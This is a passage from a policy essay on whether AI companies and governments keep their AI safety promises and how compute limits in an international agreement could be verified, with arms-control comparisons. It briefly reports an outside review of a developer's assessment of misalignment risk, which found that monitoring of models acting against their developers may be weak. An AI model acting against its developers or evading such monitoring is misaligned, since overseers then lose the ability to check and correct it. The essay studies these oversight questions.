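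Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. The company did not answer Kahn's questions.

The *New Yorker* returned to the subject in April 2026, and *OpenAI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its main findings. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share at 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute, and a researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes the claim that it kept its better hardware for work that made money.

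In the summer of 2024 a group of senators asked, in a letter published by the US Senate (2024), whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to use 20 per cent of its computing resources for safety research. On 1 August Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent "to safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. OpenAI's written reply to the senators added that the pledge had never been for one team alone.

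The original announcement partly supports the reply, since it did mention other teams. But "safety efforts" is much broader than research on controlling superhuman AI and could include ordinary work such as stopping a chatbot from giving abusive answers. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so read literally it promised far more compute than the original.

The testimony is good evidence that the team did not get a fifth. Most of the witnesses are anonymous and some were surely disappointed, but two publications heard much the same story two years apart, and Leike told part of it on the record. The testimony does not prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the deadline has not arrived, the 1 to 2 per cent is a share of a different total, and only OpenAI knows what it counts as safety work. In the invented example, a team with 1 to 2 per cent of the first year's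 compute would have had at most one unit instead of the five due under an even schedule, but the company could still say the rest was coming.

Leike told the *New Yorker* that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, OpenAI benefited from the promise as soon as it made it, and researchers who stayed because of it could not get their time back. Kahn counted at least eight safety researchers who left OpenAI in the months around the break-up, and the senators received a letter, but neither the departures nor the letter obliged the company to hand over any chips.

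### Promises that leave public traces

The same month as OpenAI's pledge, the White House announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies signed later. Nobody was assigned to monitor compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13 per cent.

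The average conceals large differences between one promise and another:

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses for which the models are unsuitable | 15 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
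| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Publishing a model's abilities is also advertising, so it is no surprise that every company did it. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it describes add up to 17.)

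A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no published evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its models. A company may also have good reasons not to publish details of its security. Wang and colleagues recognise this trade-off between transparency and security, but point out that each security criterion was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

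Some low scores had causes other than secrecy. Companies averaged only 34 per cent on their promise to pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their AI systems, though they could easily have shown that they were doing so. Promises about labelling AI-made pictures and sound scored highest, at 92 per cent, but this did not wholly reflect effort, because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

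The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group did better because the promises were a better fit with its existing business. Downs and colleagues saw the same problem in treaties with good compliance records.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a bolder set of promises to the British and South Korean governments, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish their safety frameworks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

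Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. When the frameworks were due in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not met every part of the promise. By November, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had still not published a framework. The promise to stop, however, is as hard to verify as a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and a published framework is only weak evidence that a company would stop.

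The twelve frameworks that did appear often avoid saying what the company would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would do so "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues graded the texts, not the companies' conduct, so a company with a poor framework may still run a careful laboratory, and an outsider would have trouble showing otherwise.

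### Late delivery, weaker wording and open withdrawal

Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and gave itself until 10 May to finish it. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company missed that date, and it published the final version in August. A missed deadline is about the easiest breach to prove and is often harmless, but the final version also promised less than the draft. Stelling and colleagues found that it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that the company "may notify" them.

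Google DeepMind also loosened its framework in 2025. An earlier version set one danger threshold at AI that could accelerate AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also let the company consider how much its model would add to the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues could find no clear justification for these changes, though they accept that a company may rewrite its public text without changing its practices. Either way, the changes made it harder for anyone to tell when Google DeepMind had passed its own threshold.

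Anthropic openly withdrew a promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that policy with one that contains no such unilateral commitment.

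Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the federal government had become more interested in competition than in safety, and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible, since RAND had judged protection against the most capable states "currently not possible". An executive told *TIME*, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

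Whether this was a breach depends on what the company had promised. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be a living document. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. Anthropic explained its decision, as a state leaving the Biological Weapons Convention must, but the new policy took effect without notice on the day it was announced.

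Open withdrawal is still much better than what Moscow did, because other companies and governments know that the promise is gone and can plan accordingly. But it weakens every similar promise. A pledge to pause is useful only if it holds when the company would lose a lot by pausing, and Anthropic gave up its pledge as its models were approaching the levels where that might happen.

Anthropic says the old policy led to filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into service in May 2025. The new policy commits the company to less but requires more disclosure, including a public report on the risks from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic also keeps a public list of the policy's versions. The list has no marked-up changes for the large revision in February 2026, but it does for the three small ones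 that followed by the end of May.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the index's graders share its concerns. That is a reason to be careful with the grades, but anyone can check the finding about pledges by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

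Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. All three want several companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on verifiable terms. The institute complains that none has offered to pause first, and that their proposals do not say what would start or end a pause.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make weaker ones by writing "may" instead of "will".

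### What governments have promised

States have made AI promises too, mostly about weapons, and their conduct is even harder to observe.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Official doctrine and speeches | How each country's command system works |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Which states have endorsed it, and the policies they publish | How they test and use particular systems |
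| Decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Whether the talks produce a text | Nothing relevant yet, because it limits no conduct |

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither offered any way to verify this. The statement covers only the decision itself, so using an AI system to interpret radar warnings or recommend a response would not obviously breach it, even if an officer had only two minutes to disagree. Neither leader gave up much, since few rulers want to hand that decision to anyone else. The statement is mainly useful as a shared standard, because a later government that broke it would have to repudiate it or deny the breach.

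The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding. It calls for legal reviews, testing, training and senior oversight of military AI, and lets each state decide how much to publish about them. An early version included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 did not.

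Outsiders may not be able to tell when AI has been used in a war, because a missile leaves much the same crater whether a person or a program picked the target. In 2026 journalists pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used his company's system, but said that a human had kept the final decision.

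The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments meeting in Geneva had agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Observers will be able to follow the negotiations, but compliance could be harder to check, because a weapon that requires an operator's permission to fire may need only new software to fire without it.

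### How hidden conduct has come to light

Insiders have mattered as much for AI as they did for biological weapons. OpenAI, however, required departing employees to sign an agreement letting it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company or mentioned the clause. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for this reason. After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said that he had not known of the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

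This is the clearest case of exposure changing a company's conduct, and the change took only days. The clause was in writing, so OpenAI could hardly dispute it, and dropping it was a much smaller concession than giving up a fifth of its compute. A later open letter by current and former employees prompted more questions from Congress. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman, quoting the employees as having "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Such letters from Congress can make a company restate its position in public, but they carry no penalty.

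Watchdogs can do little more than count what companies have not disclosed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now answered it. He has an interest in believing that his institute's survey has influence, and four of the nine companies still did not reply.

Companies sometimes disclose their own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, highlights the company's disclosure that a gap in its filters went unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including that AI agents once had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. The filter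 gap looks more like the unintended failures that Chayes and Chayes described than like cheating. But outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic told them, and a company that disclosed nothing would have looked safer.

Independent evaluators can now see some of what AI companies used to keep private. The best known is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That spring METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's first risk report, then updated its review because it expected the company to change the public text. This was a real but modest result, since the correction was to the company's argument and not to its models.

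In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

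The terms of that review limit how far it can reassure anyone. Jurkovic and colleagues, who work for METR, saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The terms had improved by the next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had extensive private data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether the missing material mattered. Even with this access, METR and Anthropic could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed it.

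Governments can also use intelligence. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers can find traces of this on their own systems because they can see who sends unusual numbers of questions. But the companies had not broken any agreement between the two states. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. The American developers' terms of use restrict it, but they are a much weaker basis for a penalty than a treaty would be.

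The US government can act quickly against an AI company. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The department's reason was national security, and the case involved no broken promise. Governments have not used this kind of power to enforce the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a more permanent form of inspection. He called on every leading company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify its commitments, and said that Anthropic would do so whether or not others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) says it is not. METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR shares a building with some of them, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges argues that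 an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since its reviews have included conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, but it would have to do so publicly, and other companies and governments could draw their own conclusions, much as they do when a state expels inspectors.

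## Which AI limits could be checked, and what the weapons precedents imply

METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it, but a government that wanted to limit AI in a rival country would need evidence it could gather or confirm itself. How much it could get depends mainly on what the agreement limits, since inspectors can count chips but not ideas for training models more cheaply.

The table lists six possible limits, ordered from easiest to hardest to observe. It combines several technical assessments, chiefly *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

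| What the agreement limits | Possible now or within about a year, given access | Needs years of development | No known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number and location of chips** | Count chips at declared sites, track new ones, estimate where a chip is | Chips that prove their location even if their owner tampers with them | Proving that no small hidden stock exists |
| **Large training runs** | Spot large data centres, inspect declared ones, interview staff | Confirming what a run did without seeing its secrets | Ruling out every run at undeclared sites |
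| **Total operations used** | Estimate from chip numbers, hours and power; audit records | Reliable meters on chips | Counting what undeclared chips do |
| **How people use a model** | Audit cloud companies and their customers | Proving that monitored chips run only approved models | Following a copy that has left the monitored chips |
| **Algorithmic progress** | Interview known researchers, measure past gains | Little that anyone has proposed | Finding a better method that its inventors keep secret |
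| **Capability itself** | Test a model that its owner provides | Proving that the tested model is the one in use | Showing that no stronger model exists |

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Governments could already use physical inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' records. Meters on chips, proofs of what a training run did and built-in off-switches need more research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips.

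Harack and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort, though they see severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons. Scher and Thiergart say most methods need years of work, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for the missing technology. Whether a compute limit can be verified therefore depends partly on how much access governments will grant, as it did with biological weapons.

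These are expert judgements, and few of the methods have been tested against a determined cheat. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. It rates three as highly effective, but two of those three are not yet used to enforce export controls.

### How the checks would work

Chip accounting would start at the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip and record its movements, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium.

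Chips already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced more than three-quarters of the world's advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden computing capacity the weakest point of any agreement. A very large data centre stands out because of its cooling equipment and power use, while a small one looks like many other commercial buildings. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) shows that electricity records could narrow the search considerably. But a government would have to let foreigners see those records, and inspectors would still have many sites to visit.

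A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. This reveals only a rough location and nothing about the chip's work, which makes it easier for the owner to accept. The method works only if nobody extracts the key.

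Data-centre inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register, check that the machines work, and install cameras so that no one could remove chips unnoticed. Inspections take many people, and hosts can deceive them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the alleged scheme included staging an inspection to hide that the equipment was gone.

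Cryptographic attestation is meant to prove one fact about a computer without revealing others. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it is running, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the fingerprint with the key. A foreign inspector can then confirm, without seeing the data the program used, that an approved program ran.

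During a training run, the developer would store fingerprints of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would later pick a few intervals at random and repeat that part of the training on a computer that both sides trusted. If the results matched the stored fingerprints, the developer had probably described the run truthfully.

Ansari says that some chips already have a limited form of attestation, but their makers designed it to protect cloud customers' data. It does not protect a foreign inspector against an owner who can take the chip apart, and it does not yet cover the large groups of chips that train leading models. Ansari argues that a treaty would need only chips on which tampering left traces, not chips that nobody could open. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster.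 This would produce evidence about declared clusters but could not find undeclared ones.

Baker and colleagues explain how inspectors could use such evidence to account for a data centre's whole capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and that an agreement bans training runs of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The data centre has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and a forbidden run would take at least 2.8 million of them. If inspectors can confirm permitted uses for more than 87 per cent of the hours, too few are left for a violation. With ten such data centres, they would have to confirm almost 99 per cent, because the unexplained hours at all ten could add up to one forbidden run.

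### Why a compute threshold loses its meaning

A compute threshold is useful only while training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations because models of that size can do something dangerous. At the slowest of these rates, a developer could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute after about two years. At the fastest, the developer could do so in less than seven months. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would have to watch more sites, including smaller ones, and the rule would cover more harmless work.

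The reductions are also hard to schedule in advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress partly by finding later models that match earlier ones with less compute, which is possible only once the later models exist. Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the move to the transformer. It also finds much smaller gains for small models than for large ones. A threshold that fell by a fixed percentage each year could be too strict for several years and then suddenly too loose.

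Developers also use more compute when a model runs, for example by letting it work longer on a problem. This may make the model more capable without adding to its training compute, so a training threshold misses the change. Barnett points out that inspectors might still notice if dangerous results required a large cluster. But a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few, and Ansari finds that nobody has produced a comprehensive plan for governing the compute used to run models.

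Barnett therefore thinks that an agreement meant to last more than a few months would need some limits on research. Few people can currently advance the most capable models, so inspectors could interview many of them regularly. But a state with a classified AI programme would be as reluctant to open it as Russia was to open its military laboratories. A state with no such programme would have trouble proving that it had none. And if AI systems take over the research, there will be fewer people to interview.

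### What the weapons precedents support

Many proposals for AI agreements draw lessons from the history of arms control, but the lessons differ. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements and concludes that AI agreements will probably need to be founded on effective verification. It argues that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had no inspections, that the Soviet Union exploited this on a huge scale, and that agreements with inspectors did better. Since AI may have great strategic value, states would have at least as much reason to cheat on an AI agreement.

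The critics' premises about the BWC are true, but their comparison with inspected agreements is weaker than it looks. In their own case studies, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors did. Syria kept using chemical weapons after accepting inspections, and Russia protected it in the Security Council. Russia later stopped inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. More importantly, the critics compare the BWC with an inspected treaty, when the likely alternative in 1971 was no treaty. The Soviet case shows that compliance can't be inferred from an unverified agreement, but such an agreement may still be useful to states that would have given up the weapon anyway.

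Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about verifying limits on large training runs. He argues that the main obstacles, which are secrecy, cost and a lack of precedent, are similar to ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. He therefore expects them to be manageable if governments first develop secure ways to check chips and set up a modest inspection system that they can expand. He finds that the strongest monitoring system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure.

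Those systems came after weaker ones that had failed. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme, and only its discovery persuaded governments to strengthen the rules. An AI agreement might not survive a comparable first failure. The record Baker reviews also contains only a few known attempts to cheat. The banned missile he mentions as a detected violation seems to be Russia's 9M729, which American intelligence found years after inspections under the treaty banning it had ended.

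A deeper difficulty is that better software lets the same number of chips train a more capable model every year, while the danger of each kilogram of plutonium that nuclear inspectors count stays roughly the same. Baker's analogy therefore works better for counting chips than for deciding how many are safe.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that AI worsens Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor large training runs. Records of chip use might show that a country was complying, but they might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its computing. Better analysis would extract more secrets from the same records, even years after they were collected. Governments would then release less, leaving more doubt, which domestic opponents could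 use to demand more intrusive checks.

Daley supports the last step with the nuclear test talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology.

His warning is sound, but he does not show how strong the effect would be. Rival governments already study each other's satellite images, power use, publications and hiring, so treaty records might add little to what they know. Designers can also limit what the records reveal. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory was meant to do this, and so is attestation. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to confirm exactly what inspectors collect and keep, but he concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

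James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes two options for AI agreements without verification. One is a political commitment by the leaders of the United States, China and Russia not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. The other is a set of performance thresholds, like the range and payload limits that states use to control missile exports. He thinks the leaders are unlikely to make the commitment and that nobody understands AI well enough to set lasting thresholds, so he calls AI agreements premature.

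Leaders have since shown some willingness to make political commitments. In November 2026, the American treasury secretary said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he described the agreement as a major achievement of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A pledge like the one Lewis describes would also add little to existing law, because the BWC already bans developing biological weapons by any means, including AI.

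Lewis argues for waiting, but if the technical work takes years, governments that start it only when they want an agreement will not have the tools to check compliance. Daley recalls that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that were later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Governments can do this kind of work before agreeing on any limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends in an August 2026 report that industry and government build a fully verifiable data centre and test verification methods there.

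In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research group, called it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. It argued that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a good objection to limits on capability but a poor one to limits on chips, because compute and chip factories are physical things that inspectors can count.

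### How closely AI resembles biology

AI and biology are both dual use, and private companies own much of the equipment in both fields. Like Pfizer in 1994, AI companies might have to expose trade secrets to foreign visitors, while the reassurance would go to their government. Secrecy would also make outsiders depend on insiders for information. Pasechnik revealed where to look for the Soviet programme, and former staff have revealed most of what outsiders know about how much compute OpenAI gave its safety team.

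Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether work is legal depends on its purpose. An AI agreement could instead forbid any training run above a compute threshold, so inspectors who can measure the run would not have to judge anyone's intentions. An agreement that limits how people use a model would lose this advantage, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden military research from permitted medical research, as they would in a biological laboratory.

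Large AI clusters are also easier to detect than germ weapons, because training the largest models takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few factories make those chips. Vaynman and Volpe's prediction that AI would fall in their "dead zone" seems right for software but too pessimistic for the largest training clusters.

But governments may want advanced AI much more than they wanted germ weapons. Under Coe and Vaynman's closed-deal condition, the more a government could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be. Secrecy would also hamper an AI cheat less than it hampered Moscow, because a government could use a hidden model every day for research, espionage or planning. Daley adds that if a large lead in AI would last, the leading country might not want even an agreement that only gave each side warning.

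Compute is therefore easier to monitor than biology, but it probably needs much closer monitoring. The BWC is a good guide to how secret work is discovered, but it gives little reason to expect that an equally unverified limit on AI would restrain a government that badly wanted to break it.

### Would discovery after ten years help?

Pasechnik's evidence was still useful after more than fourteen years because the Soviet programme was still running. A ten-year delay would matter more in AI, because even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 59,000-fold in that time. If an agreement slowed research enough to limit efficiency growth to 50 per cent a year, as Parshall assumes for a strict regime, the fall would still be almost 60-fold. By the time anyone discovered a forbidden training run, many more people might be able to repeat it.

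Parshall calculates that under such a regime secret compute would lose its value in about two years, since later training runs would use better hardware and methods. He compares the secret model with what a newer run could produce, but countries that kept the agreement would not have carried out that run. The cheat's lead over them could last as long as they complied, so late discovery could still be worrying.

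Discovery would also come too late to undo the violation. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that no state could prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. In Daley's words, detection after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Iklé thought that merely undoing a violation was too weak a deterrent, and in this case even that might be impossible.

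Monitoring that is good enough for a long-running programme like Biopreparat can easily miss a single training run. Suppose that national means have a one-in-ten chance each month of exposing secret work. They would have about a 98 per cent chance of exposing a three-year programme, but a six-month training run would finish undetected more than half the time.

Even late discovery could reveal a laboratory that was still working and show the other parties that they should stop relying on the agreement, but a government should not count on late discovery for protection.

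### Reducing the damage from undetected cheating

Some cheating might go unnoticed, so governments could try to make it less useful and more likely to leak. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews among the checks that states could introduce soonest, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people knew, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them would report it that year.

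The Soviet case suggests that this is too hopeful. Few of Biopreparat's thousands of staff officially knew the truth, and those who did risked severe punishment. A useful whistleblower programme would need a confidential way to reach foreign or international officials and a safe country to go to afterwards. IFP wants Congress to legislate whistleblower protections, but an American law would not protect an engineer in China. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter asking for international tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The letter shows that many American insiders are willing to speak about policy, but signing it did not require them to expose a state secret. If AI does more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who might talk.

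The parties could also agree on responses before anyone cheats. Daley proposes that they define a serious breach and match it with escalating consequences, such as closer inspection and then the loss of access to each other's markets. Small first steps would do less harm after a false alarm, and governments might be more willing to take them than to abandon the agreement. The parties would also need a way to raise doubts with each other. In September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They could also use it to ask about suspicious activity, but it does not oblige either government to answer truthfully.

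Hedging means preparing for the possibility that the other side is cheating, as Nixon did in 1969. For AI, IFP recommends better defences against cyber and biological attacks, and national means of monitoring foreign compute. These defences would be worth having even if everybody complied. Other hedges could undermine an agreement. IFP also wants tighter export controls to extend the American lead, and Beijing could reasonably see such controls as a reason not to limit itself. A research team kept ready in case the agreement collapses might look to other countries much like a team preparing to break it.

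Governments could also limit things they can see, even if these are only roughly related to the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superhuman AI. Besides banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, it would track chip production and move all but small groups of chips into monitored data centres. If inspectors could account reliably for new chips, a cheat would have to rely mainly on chips hidden before the agreement began, and these would become outdated.

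A limit on chip production or on the number of large data centres would be cruder than a limit on dangerous models. It would hold back some harmless work and gradually become less effective as training methods improved. But the parties could check each other's compliance much more easily, as countries could with limits on battleships between the wars.
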